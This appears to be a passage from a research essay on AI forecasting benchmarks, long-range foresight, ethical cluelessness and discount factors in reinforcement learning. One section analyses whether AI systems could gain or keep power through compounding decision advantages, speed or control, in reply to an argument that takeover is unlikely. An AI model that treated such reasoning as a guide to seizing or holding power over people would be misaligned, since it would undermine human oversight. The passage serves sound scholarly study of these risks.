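Neither of the 2026 differences is statistically significant, but the best individual people still had an edge. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that professionals took the top four places in the summer. According to Metaculus, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring. The bots did relatively well that spring on numeric questions and worse on multiple-choice questions, though the samples were small.

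de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes a similar change in the Metaculus Cup, where bots held five of the top ten places in August. A year earlier, de Neufville, who now works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models could not compete with the best people. Over weeks and months, that is no longer true.

### Ahead of the market early, behind it late

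*LLM-as-a-Prophet* describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark that compares forecasts by how long before the outcome the models made them. It gives every model the same news reports and market prices, then asks for probabilities. On 1,367 events that had resolved by October 2025, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market had 0.187, each give or take 0.006. Betting a dollar on each contract according to GPT-5's forecasts would have returned an average of 94 cents.

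Several leading models were more accurate than the market well before an event resolved, but the market overtook them as the outcome approached. This happened because traders react to breaking news within minutes, and some sports markets stay open during the match, while the models have only the reports that a search program has already collected. The overall scores exclude forecasts from the last three hours before resolution because those mainly measure access to news.

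They interpret the early advantage as a sign that models can combine background knowledge well when the evidence is noisy. That may be right, but the models already had the market price and only needed to improve on it. Early prices may also be easy to improve on if few people are trading yet.

Sport accounted for 76% of the events, and a week is a long time before a football match, so "early" here does not mean years ahead. A model that on Monday forecasts Saturday's result better than the market does has shown that it can weigh the form of two teams, which is a very different task from forecasting which industries will dominate an economy in 2040.

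### Stronger models on the same questions

If ignorance causes much of the error, stronger models should do better on the same questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues tested this in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026). AI agents wrote 1,499 questions, mostly from news articles, on topics such as court cases, diplomacy and economic data. Other agents looked up the answers in January 2026.

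About 29% of the events happened, so a forecaster who always gave that base rate would have scored 0.207. The skill column is calculated from this score and the published ones.

| Model | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 | 0.35 |

Gemini 3 Pro worked from research that GPT-5 had done earlier, so its lead over GPT-5 probably reflects better judgement rather than better searching. More effort also helped when Bosse and colleagues had the system break each question into smaller ones, which improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132 on a subset of the questions.

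Much of the weaker models' error was therefore avoidable. But the agents gathered their evidence in late October 2025 and every question was due to resolve by the end of December, so the longest horizon was about ten weeks. To test Barak and Edelman's claim, we would need to know whether the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash is smaller at ten years than at ten weeks.

### Beyond a year or two

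Hardly any scored AI forecasts reach that far. Language models have been serious forecasters for only a few years, and most tournaments use questions that resolve soon so that results can be announced quickly. For example, the questions in Metaculus's spring tournament all resolved by May 2026. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has 38 scored questions with horizons of about three years, but its forecasters were human.

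Researchers can test a model on past events, but the answers may be in its training data or turn up in its searches. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of recent analyses, discusses a system that appeared to match superforecasters in this kind of test, with a Brier score of 0.108 against their 0.111. Its developers found that about 1.65% of search results leaked later information. They also tested the system on 64 live markets, which were too few to show whether its forecasts were better or worse than the market's.

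Skill at forecasting other subjects has carried over badly to forecasting AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had come closer. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when these leaders said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months.

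AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress, as human forecasters have. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems, that year. AI solved one within months. Some experts told Alexander they saw no special weakness in this area, and these misses, like those in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, are not independent. Even so, AI systems that matched the best human forecasters also shared their error.

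### Long tasks and long foresight

AI agents have quickly become better at working alone on long tasks, which can look like an improvement in foresight. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's task horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Length means how long the task would take a skilled person. In March 2025, METR put the best model's horizon at about an hour and found that it had been doubling roughly every seven months. Later models have horizons far longer than an hour.

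Completing a long task is a different ability from forecasting far ahead, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a task has 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and an agent gets each step right 99.3% of the time. The agent will finish the task about half the time. If its error rate halves, it can manage about 200 steps at the same success rate, whereas halving the starting error of a weather forecast extends the forecast's range by only a day or two.

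Most software tasks also let an agent run its program, see what went wrong and try again, so it has little need to predict the results. Translating a thousand-page manual might take a person a year and require no forecasts, while deciding whether to take out a 25-year mortgage takes an afternoon but depends on future interest rates, earnings and house prices.

Simulated businesses come closer to testing long-range planning. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 test from Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending machine for months of simulated time, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. In the first results, the best models usually made money, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Some agents misread delivery schedules or forgot what they had ordered. Fixing these errors would make an agent better at keeping track of its current situation, and so more reliable, but wouldn't show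 that it could see further ahead.

Good results are also easier to achieve in such a simulation than in a real market, because the agent can learn from each day's sales how customers respond to prices, and the rules governing customers' behaviour stay much the same. A real shopkeeper might face an unexpected competitor, recession or road closure.

Planning also depends on forecasting what would happen *if* the planner took some action. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on these "if" questions about a year before he wrote, and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on "if" questions. So an agent could predict next month's inflation as well as people do, but be worse than them at choosing a policy to reduce it.

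### Replies to Barak and Edelman

An agent might gain a large advantage over ten years without predicting anything ten years ahead. Suppose two firms of equal size each make one important decision per working day, or 250 a year. Each good decision grows the firm by 1%, and each bad one shrinks it by 1%. The people running one firm make good decisions 52% of the time, and the AI system running the other does so 55% of the time.

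After a year, the AI firm will typically be 16% larger than its rival, but there is about a one in four chance that it won't be ahead. After ten years, the human firm will typically have grown to 2.4 times its original size and the AI firm to nearly 11 times. The AI firm will then typically be about 4.5 times as large as its rival, with about a 98% chance of being ahead. An outsider could predict the winner more confidently over ten years than over one, even though neither firm could forecast far ahead.

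This reply depends on gains lasting and luck averaging out. The gap would be smaller if a single recession could wipe out years of growth, or if the human firm could copy its rival's best decisions. Barak and Edelman could also point out that every decision in the example is short-term. They want to compare AI with people who have AI advisers. If advisers raised the human firm's success rate to 54.5%, the AI firm would typically be only 28% larger after ten years.

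The dispute then depends on how much a firm loses by requiring human approval. Reviewers take time and may sometimes reject a good suggestion. If both firms decided correctly 55% of the time, but the AI firm made four decisions a day while human review limited its rival to one, the AI firm would typically be twice as large after a year. Few firms make a thousand decisions a year that matter this much, but in fast-moving contests such as computer hacking, speed could matter more than foresight.

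Planners can also choose situations that are easier to predict. A business that cannot forecast interest rates can borrow at a fixed rate. A chess player who is ahead often exchanges pieces to reach a simpler position that she knows how to win. An agent that can choose which parts of the world to depend on therefore has an easier forecasting problem than predicting the world in general. But a fixed rate usually costs more at first, and a losing opponent will try to keep the position complicated.

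Control can sometimes replace prediction. After 100 steps of a random walk, the typical deviation from the starting point is ten times the size of one step. If an agent can observe the value and remove half of any deviation before each new step, the typical deviation never exceeds about 1.15 times the size of one step, however long the process runs. A thermostat works in much the same way, which is why we can predict the temperature of a heated room next January without predicting January's weather.

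But a thermostat works only if its heater is powerful enough and nobody keeps opening the window. An AI system would similarly need considerable influence to keep events on course, and people with capable AI tools of their own could resist it. This reply explains how an AI system that already had power might keep it, but gives less reason to think that the system could gain power in the first place.

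One reader commented on Barak and Edelman's essay that an AI system needs to find only one long-term strategy that gives it a significant advantage, so the essay would have to rule out every such strategy. Proving a takeover impossible would require that, but Barak and Edelman claim only that it is unlikely. They might also answer that the system would still have to recognise the winning strategy among many that merely look good.

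Another reader questioned the distinction between long-term leaders and short-term engineers and scientists. The mathematician Richard Hamilton, for example, outlined a possible proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, well before anyone knew the approach would work. Grigori Perelman later turned the outline into a proof. If good research needs long-term plans like this, restricting AI scientists to short-term goals may prevent people from getting the full benefit of their work.

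Barak and Edelman themselves mention chess as an awkward precedent. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and computers could beat computers alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero greatly raised the standard of computer play, presumably because the human partner no longer adds anything. Barak and Edelman think business and politics are too unpredictable for the same thing to happen there. But unpredictability alone is not enough to support their case. Human judgement would also have to add something to an AI system's own judgement in an unpredictable world, or the system would lose nothing by acting without it.

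### Evidence that would decide between them

Barak and Edelman's argument implies that the lead of strong forecasters over weak ones should shrink towards zero as the horizon grows. ForecastBench could help test this because it collects up to eight forecasts on each of its database questions. If the institute published each model's skill at every horizon, anyone could see how quickly the gap between models narrows. The results would be most useful if separated by subject, since better forecasters may have little advantage on exchange rates but a large one on battery costs.

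Such a test needs many questions. Suppose an event's true probability is 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The better forecaster's expected Brier score is only 0.01 lower, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. It would take about 340 independent questions like this for the expected difference to reach two standard errors. Long-range questions are rarely independent, because one war or financial crisis can decide dozens of them, so the real number would be larger.

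Researchers could test long-range forecasting without waiting decades by training a model only on text from before, say, 2000 and asking it to forecast the next 25 years. They would have to make sure that the training data included no later text, and a model trained on so much less text might forecast poorly for that reason alone. Comparing several such models of different strengths would help, because they would all be limited in the same way.

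Researchers can use games to test planning itself. Alexander describes the Forecasting Research Institute's use of Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on, as often as they like. They could set an AI system that plans freely against an equally capable one that must justify each move by its near-term benefits, then gradually add more random events. If the free planner's advantage disappeared as the game became less predictable, that would support Barak and Edelman, who called for research on how noise affects AI systems of different sizes.

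Companies may eventually provide more direct evidence, since some will let AI systems set strategy while others will use similar systems only as advisers. A lasting difference in growth between the two groups would count against Barak and Edelman, unless it came only from faster decisions or lower wage bills.

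## Whether the effects of an action can be predicted when events cannot

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns forecasts of events, such as a recession, a border change or a new technology, but a choice between two actions depends on how their effects differ. Comparing the actions requires only an estimate of that difference, as Greaves (2016) points out in *Cluelessness*. This can be much easier to make than an estimate of everything that would follow from each action.

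### What cancels out

Imagine a region whose income swings so unpredictably that no forecast beats the long-run average even a year ahead. A training programme would raise that income by 1 unit, and 2% of the remaining gain would fade each year. Booms and recessions will come whether or not the region runs the programme, so they disappear when we subtract one future from the other. After t years, this leaves

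expected difference = 0.98^t

which is about 0.36 after 50 years and 0.13 after 100. (The figures would be the same if the gain did not fade but had a 2% chance each year of meeting what Tarsney calls a nullifying event.) Over all future years, the gain adds up to 1/0.02, or 50 units. An official who discounted it by another 2% a year, because regional income is so hard to forecast, would wrongly halve it.

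Events cancel out completely only if they would happen, and matter equally, under both actions. A flood wall is a case where they don't, because it encourages people to build behind it. Suppose the wall is worth 1 unit in a normal year, but costs 30 units in a year when water comes over the top and reaches the extra homes. If the yearly chance of such a flood is q, the wall's expected value per year is

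(1 − q) − 30q = 1 − 31q

This is 0.69 if q is 1% and −0.55 if q is 5%. A planner who has no idea how likely extreme floods are can't tell whether the wall does more good than harm.

An action's own consequences can also branch. One trainee starts a company and another moves away and marries, and after enough changes like these the two futures contain different people, different firms and even different recessions. If income has a standard deviation of σ in both futures, and the correlation between them is c, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

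σ × √(2(1 − c))

With σ at 10, this is 1.4 when c is 0.99 and 14 when c is zero. The expected difference after 50 years may still be 0.36, but researchers would need about 6,000 independent comparisons to detect it at two standard errors when c is zero, compared with about 60 when c is 0.99. Branching therefore makes effects hard to learn from experience, even if it leaves the expected effect unchanged.

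Not knowing whether the effect is good or bad is a more serious problem. If there is a 40% chance that the programme would lower income by 1 unit instead of raising it by 1, the expected gain is 0.2 at the start and 0.07 after 50 years. At 50%, the expected gain is zero at every horizon, however slowly the effect fades.

### Following people for twenty years

A randomised trial measures differences of this kind directly, because both groups live through the same events. *Twenty Year Economic Impacts of Deworming* (Hamory, Miguel and colleagues, 2021) followed up Kenyan children from an experiment that treated some schools for intestinal worms earlier than others. Up to 20 years later, those who had received two to three extra years of treatment were spending 14% more than the rest, earning 13% more per hour and working 9% more hours outside farming. Both groups had lived through the violence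 after Kenya's 2007 election, so nobody had to predict it to measure the effect of the treatment.

The gain in earnings cannot have simply faded from the start, since it could appear only once the children had grown up and found work. Hamory and colleagues estimate that the programme's return to society was 37% a year, which they consider conservative. But most of the benefits went to males and to older participants, so the averages may be a poor guide for young girls. The effective tracking rate was 84%, which is high after so long but leaves room for error if the missing people fared differently.

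Few other trials have run for nearly as long. *Using RCTs to Estimate Long-Run Impacts in Development Economics* reports that several randomised trials found large, lasting benefits, but that researchers have followed up relatively few trials. Researchers may be more inclined to trace participants when the early results looked good, which would make the published follow-ups exaggerate how long effects usually last.

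An action can have a lasting effect that nobody could have foreseen. The economist David Rhys Bernard and a colleague studied whether people can predict such effects, using seven trials that measured effects over at least five years. They collected 25,980 forecasts of the trials' short-run and long-run results from 511 people. Bernard's earlier *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects* described a plan to add highly skilled forecasters. Experienced forecasters and academics were more accurate than lay people. This is some evidence of foresight, but a planner would also want to know whether they beat a simple rule such as "the effect will disappear".

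In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, expert forecasters were too optimistic about a programme's effects, and hearing that a pilot had found no effect did little to change their minds.

Bernard has also tested a statistical method that does not rely on judgement. Researchers use existing data to learn how early outcomes, such as school attendance, relate to later ones, such as adult earnings. They then use the early outcomes from a trial to predict later earnings for the treatment and control groups, and compare the predictions. This works only if the early outcomes capture every route by which the treatment affects earnings. If deworming raises earnings partly through better health, but the trial recorded only schooling, the method will miss part of the gain.

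*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) compared such predictions with the results of nine long trials in poor countries. The predictions were too low on average with every version of the method. A planner who lowered them further because the outcomes were far away would have made them less accurate. But nine trials is a small sample, and the same doubt applies about which trials researchers choose to follow up.

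### Close votes and old maps

The effects of some political decisions last much longer than any trial. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff traced more than 800 state policies that American voters had narrowly approved or rejected since 1900. Whether a measure gets 50.1% or 49.9% of the vote is largely luck, so policies that just passed should otherwise resemble those that just failed. Passing made a policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later.

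The effect must start near 100 points, since at first a policy that passes is in force and one that fails usually isn't. A drop to 40 points over a century is an average loss of about 0.9% a year, less than half the rate in the training example. The effect is smaller for popular policies, because many of those that fail would pass later anyway. Freitas-Groff estimates that it is about a quarter smaller after 100 years for policies with more than 55% support. These figures describe only whether a policy survives. Someone voting in 1920 would also have had to predict whether it would still do any good.

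Other economists have reported effects lasting several centuries, including the link Thorstad mentions between the slave trade and lower trust in parts of Africa today. They usually compare many places and check whether those with a certain history now differ from the rest. The economist Morgan Kelly thinks much of this evidence is a statistical illusion, because neighbouring places tend to resemble each other in almost everything.

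Suppose a researcher has data on 500 towns and finds a correlation of 0.4 between deaths in a seventeenth-century war and income today. If the towns were independent, the standard error would be about 1/√500, or 0.045, and the correlation would be almost nine standard errors from zero. But if the towns form ten clusters whose members are nearly identical, the data amount to about ten independent observations. The standard error is then about 0.32, and the correlation could easily have arisen by chance. In a short article on this problem, Kelly shows two maps of computer-generated noise, labels one "historical" and the other "modern", and finds that one appears to explain the other.

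*The standard errors of persistence* (Kelly, 2019) re-examined 27 studies from leading journals. In most of them, artificial noise with a similar geographical pattern could explain the modern outcome about as well as the historical variable did. When Kelly later applied three basic checks for geographical trends to 25 studies, the estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the best-known results were no longer statistically significant. *Persistence, randomization, and spatial noise* reports that few of twenty studies did much better than noise. A new version of *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024) turns the comparison with noise into two standard tests, one replacing the historical variable with noise and the other replacing the modern outcome.

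This critique weakens the evidence that effects last for centuries, but it does not show that they fade. Data equivalent to ten independent places could also fail to reveal a real but moderate effect. Some evidence on the other side, such as comparisons of heavily and lightly bombed districts in Vietnam, may also be too limited to detect such an effect.

### The bandit and the old lady

Trials and referendum studies measure a few chosen outcomes, while an action may affect everyone who lives later. The philosopher James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that these further effects leave us almost entirely ignorant of whether an action is for the best. Shiller quotes Lenman's main example in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. Around 100 BC, a bandit in what is now southern Germany spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She turns out to be an ancestor of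 Adolf Hitler, so sparing her leads to millions of deaths.

Even trivial acts can have such consequences, like the shopping trip that changes who is born centuries later. Lenman was arguing against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* give the last steps of his argument. The Holocaust also changed who was born afterwards, so a consequentialist can hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting it. But we plainly can tell, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism must be false.

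Greaves argues that the unforeseen good and bad effects of an action almost certainly won't cancel out. Suppose that helping an old lady across the road does 1 unit of good and also has 10,000 unforeseen effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1 unit. As in a random walk, these effects will typically add up to a net gain or loss of about 100 units. The chance that helping her turns out for the best is therefore only slightly above 50%.

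Its expected value is still 1 unit, because for every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past her does. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it should not trouble anyone who chooses by expected value.

Lenman objected to treating possibilities as equally likely just because we can't tell which is more likely. The resulting probabilities can depend on how we divide up the possibilities, as they did with the city's wet and dry scenarios. Greaves accepts that no fully general rule of this kind can be right. But she thinks some restricted version must be, since the statistics behind medical trials also start from assumptions like this, and the example of the old lady seems a clear case where it applies.

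Burch-Brown replies in *Clues for Consequentialists* that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences even if we cannot trace the effects of any single act. A million acts like helping the old lady would do a million units of foreseen good. If the unforeseen effects are independent, they would typically add or subtract only about 100,000 units in total.

Shiller suggests that the effects of routine acts may fade after all, provided that history contains enough genuine chance. He imagines two coins, one that lands heads 98% of the time and one that lands tails just as often. You toss one repeatedly, switching to the other whenever a toss goes against the coin's bias. The hundredth toss will match the starting coin's bias just under 51% of the time. Each toss removes 4% of the starting coin's remaining influence, so the influence fades as it does in the training example, but at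 twice the rate. Hitler might not have existed without the bandit's mercy, but on this view it hardly changed the chance that someone like him would. The argument fails if everything is determined in advance.

### Reasons that point both ways

Greaves thinks other choices are harder because we have specific reasons to expect large indirect effects in both directions, and no clear way to weigh them. She calls this complex cluelessness. Bed nets, for example, may increase the population by saving children from malaria. Some people think the world already has too many people, while others think a larger population would produce more inventions. Foreign charities that provide health care may also reduce the pressure on governments to provide it. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we can't assume that the effects cancel out.

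*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a 2019 discussion note, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. The boundary does look hard to draw, because even helping someone across a road might encourage other people to be kind or make drivers impatient.

Mogensen's *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) applies the idea to a donor choosing between two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets and can save a young child's life for about $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. The nets seem far better, but if 10¹³ future lives are at stake, the low figure Thorstad used for asteroids, a rise of one in ten trillion in the risk of human extinction would cancel out the life saved. Mogensen doubts that our evidence about population, technology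 and the environment can rule out such a tiny change.

He suggests that the donor's beliefs should therefore consist of a set of probability assignments instead of one. Under the "maximality rule", she should prefer one charity only if it has the higher expected value under every assignment in the set. If the expected value of the nets is 50 lives higher than that of the wishes under one assignment and 50 lives lower under another, she need not prefer either charity, so both donations are permissible.

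The rule can allow people to turn down a certain gain. Suppose the chance of rain could be anything from 10% to 80%. One bet wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and another wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain, but the rule allows people to decline both because each bet has a negative expected value somewhere in the range. Mogensen acknowledges this fault but finds comparable faults in the alternatives, such as always assuming the worst.

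Adding other options might change the result. If nets do harm by increasing the population, paying for family planning would presumably do more good than either charity. A stricter rule that permits only options that are best under at least one assignment might then exclude granting wishes. Mogensen is unsure whether a suitable alternative always exists, since many programmes that seem sensible don't work.

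In an online discussion of Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness", one reader objects that people should always settle on a single probability, and that Mogensen's argument would also leave us clueless about our own interests. Greaves also observes that choosing a career or deciding whether to have children raises the same difficulty, and that most people manage by making some arbitrary judgement. She leaves open whether donors worry too much or she has missed the real source of their worry.

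Mogensen suspects that projects aimed directly at the far future face the same problem, because there is so little evidence that they work. He is still inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, but he has no theory of choice that supports those rankings while taking full account of how little we know.

### Consequences nobody has thought of

The discussion so far assumes that the donor knows what she is uncertain about. Greaves and MacAskill suggest setting aside some probability for possibilities nobody has considered, but she would also need to know whether those possibilities favour her action. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that we cannot estimate whether they do precisely enough to compare strategies by their total consequences.

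Suppose the consequences we can think of make action A better than action B by 10 units, and we leave a 30% chance for possibilities we have missed. If A would be better by x units on average in those cases, its overall advantage is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × x = 7 + 0.3x

If x is zero, A is better by 7 units. But if we know only that x lies between −100 and 100, A could be anywhere from 23 units worse to 37 units better. Thorstad would start from zero when we know nothing about an action's long-run effects. DiGiovanni denies that our ignorance justifies such an exact figure. He concludes that people who care equally about everyone affected should suspend judgment about which strategy is better overall. This goes further than Thorstad's point about options we haven't noticed, because it also undermines comparisons between the options we know about.

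In a later summary, *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments*, DiGiovanni divides the argument into three premises so that critics can say which one they reject. Several did so in August 2026, when the EA Forum held a *Cluelessness Critiques Week* and published selected essays from a competition. Some critics think he sets too high a standard for preferring one action to another, because he requires an argument about idealised expected value, which nobody can calculate.

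*The Train to Arbitraryland* asks when we understand a decision well enough to trust our best guess, and when we must suspend judgment. DiGiovanni recognises some version of this problem, but thinks we must suspend judgment about what is best for everyone, everywhere and at all times. The essay replies that there must be at least some contrived situations in which we could make that judgment. If so, it is unclear why no real decision could come close enough to those situations for us to judge it too.

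A long trial also offers a partial answer, because it measures the total effect on participants' earnings, including any part that came about in ways nobody had thought of. The researchers in Kenya did not need to list every way that fewer worms might change a person's working life. DiGiovanni could respond that the trial did not measure effects on people outside it or over the next thousand years, which an impartial altruist must also consider.

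*Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* accepts that unawareness is a serious challenge, but recommends starting with the reasons for and against particular actions instead of their effect on global welfare. A government could then treat children for worms because the treatment is likely to improve their lives, even if it has no idea how that will affect the year 3000. But it could no longer claim to know that this was the best use of the money for everyone who will ever live.

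## Whether AI agents should plan with shorter horizons

The designer of an AI agent has to decide how much weight to give later rewards. In reinforcement learning, the discount factor γ sets this weight, and designers use it in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can define success, as when a company judges a delivery robot by its rewards over roughly the next hundred steps. It can also be a setting in the program that picks the robot's actions. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish these uses in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They treat the first, the evaluation γ, as a fixed part of the problem. The designer can set the second, the planning γ, to whatever value yields the most reward as measured by the evaluation γ.

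An agent with a perfect model of its world and unlimited computing time does best when it plans over the same horizon used to judge its performance. Jiang and colleagues showed that an agent that has learned its model from limited data can do better by planning over a shorter horizon, even when its performance is judged over the longer one.

### A robot with too little data

Suppose the delivery robot can move to another district. Moving costs 1 unit of reward, and from the next step onwards the robot earns d units more per step than it does now (or less, if d is negative). With an evaluation γ of 0.99, moving is worth

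−1 + d × (0.99 + 0.99² + …) = −1 + 99d

so the robot should move if d is above about 0.01. With a planning γ of 0.9, the later steps would add up to only 9d, and the robot would move only if d were above 0.11.

The robot doesn't know d, but it has made some trial deliveries in the new district and plans as if their average result were the truth. Suppose districts typically differ by 0.1 per step in either direction, and a single trial typically misses the true difference by 1. After ten trials, the average is still mostly noise. The formula for D that Thorstad uses gives a best estimate of d that is only 1/11 of the observed difference. The robot should therefore move only if the observed difference is above 0.11, and planning with γ = 0.9 makes it do so. As trials accumulate, the best planning γ rises towards 0.99.

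| Trial deliveries | Share of the observed difference to believe | Best planning γ | Effective planning horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 0.90 | 10 steps |
| 100 | 50% | 0.980 | 50 steps |
| 900 | 90% | 0.989 | 90 steps |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0.99 | 100 steps |

The benefit is small in this example. After ten trials, a robot that plans with γ = 0.9 gains an average of 0.76 units from choosing whether to move, and one that plans with γ = 0.99 gains 0.70. A robot given the true difference would gain about 3.5. The designer could get the same result as planning with γ = 0.9 by leaving the planning γ at 0.99 and having the robot divide the observed difference by 11. That correction is better if the robot compares several districts and has more data on some than on others, because no single γ would suit them all.

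### Ignoring the future and trusting a bad model

Jiang and colleagues derived a limit on how much an agent can lose by planning with a given γ. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state the agent might be in. The loss is the gap between the best possible policy and the agent's own, judged by the evaluation γ from whichever starting state makes the gap largest. With probability at least 1 − δ,

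loss ≤ R × (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n)

Here R is the largest possible reward for one step, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and n is how many times the agent has tried each action in each state. Π is the number of policies that are the best choice at that planning γ in at least one world with the same rewards.

The part before the plus sign is the loss from ignoring the future. It shrinks to zero as the planning γ approaches the evaluation γ. The part after it is the loss from trusting a bad model, which grows with γ and shrinks as data accumulate. The trade-off is easier to see in terms of horizons. If H is the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and H_eval is the same thing for the evaluation γ, the bound becomes

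loss ≤ R × (H_eval − H + kH²/√n)

where k = √(2 ln(2SAΠ/δ)). Each extra step of planning saves at most R, but the damage a bad model can do grows with the square of the horizon. If we treat k as fixed, the bound is lowest at H = √n/(2k), so an agent needs four times as much data to justify looking twice as far ahead. With ten states, two actions and 95% confidence, k is at most about 5.2. The best horizon is then just under 10 steps with 10,000 samples of each action in each state, and about 96 steps with a million.

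Π matters because a planner can overfit, much as a statistician can by fitting a complicated curve to a few points. At γ = 0, only one policy can be best (barring ties), the one that takes the highest immediate reward in every state. Jiang and colleagues proved that the number of policies that can be best never falls as γ rises, and that near γ = 1 almost all policies can be. With more policies to choose from, the planner is more likely to find one that looks excellent only because of errors in the model.

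The bound is far too cautious to use for choosing a horizon. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) applied it to random problems of this size and found that it favoured the full horizon only above about 900,000 samples. In simulations, agents benefited from planning ahead with much less data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 such problems and gave the agent between 5 and 50 short runs of experience in each. Loss was lowest at an intermediate γ, which rose with the amount of data but averaged no more than about 0.65, a horizon of less than three steps. With 50 runs, the agent had tried each action in each state about 25 times. With so little data, choosing γ by the bound would mean not planning ahead at all.

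However, planning with a short horizon does little harm in random problems. Each action led to one of five states picked at random from the ten, so its effects faded within a few steps and a short-sighted agent missed little. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016) found that, for agents with accurate models, the loss from a short horizon depends on the structure of the problem. For instance, an agent loses nothing by planning with γ = 0 if its actions don't influence which state comes next, but the agent may lose a great deal if one action can permanently close off half the states.

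The same trade-off appears when an agent has an accurate model but limited time to plan. Jiang and colleagues tested a program that controls a rock-collecting rover by simulating many possible futures before each move. With 5,000 simulated futures per move, the rover earned the most reward when the program looked a moderate number of steps ahead. The best number of steps increased with 20,000 simulations and again with 100,000. In *POMRL*, Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) gave an agent a series of similar problems, and what it learned from earlier ones also allowed it to plan further ahead in later ones.

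### What a lower γ does to the estimates

Arumugam and colleagues got much the same benefit without changing γ. They had the agent plan as if some of its own later actions would be random, which stops it from relying on long, precise sequences of moves. A moderate amount of randomness worked best, and the best amount fell as data accumulated. They describe the results as essentially a mirror image of those for γ. An agent with a poor model apparently benefits from simple plans, and shortening the horizon is only one way to simplify them.

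Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, made the connection exact for a common family of learning algorithms, which estimate the value of each state from its reward and the estimated value of the next state. Lowering γ in such an algorithm has the same effect as keeping γ_eval, scaling up the rewards by γ_eval/γ and adding a penalty of

λ × (estimated value)², where λ = (γ_eval − γ)/(2γ)

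Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9, for example, is equivalent to keeping it at 0.99, setting λ to 0.05 and making rewards 10% larger. Statisticians call this kind of penalty regularisation. It pulls large estimates towards zero, because large estimates from small samples are often flukes.

A lower γ does little to correct the value estimates for states the agent has rarely visited, which are the least reliable, because the penalty applies each time the agent visits a state. In experiments on small grids, Amit and colleagues found that a lower γ helped most when data were scarce and spread evenly over the states. A standard penalty on the size of the estimates did about as well.

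An agent may also lack information about its current state. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) made groups of states look identical to the agent in 10,000 random ten-state problems. The fewer states the agent could tell apart, the less it tended to gain from a long horizon, and when all the states looked the same, γ = 0 was enough. They then trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart. With accurate sensors, the longest horizon they tried worked best. With moderate noise, a shorter horizon could do better, and with heavy noise, no agent learned the task at any γ.

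Sometimes a long horizon makes training less effective. In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop and judged it by its total undiscounted reward. In theory, a higher discount factor γ should have brought the robot closer to maximizing that total. Performance improved up to γ = 0.99 but got worse beyond that, which they attribute to noise in the learning process. The turning point depends on the task and the algorithm, so 0.99 is not a general limit.

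### Learning from a result that comes late

Most of these results come from small simulated problems. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on long tasks, and they often score the whole attempt at the end, for example by whether a finished program passes its tests. They may apply little or no discounting within the attempt, so its length sets the horizon. The difficulty is working out which of hundreds of steps deserve the credit or blame.

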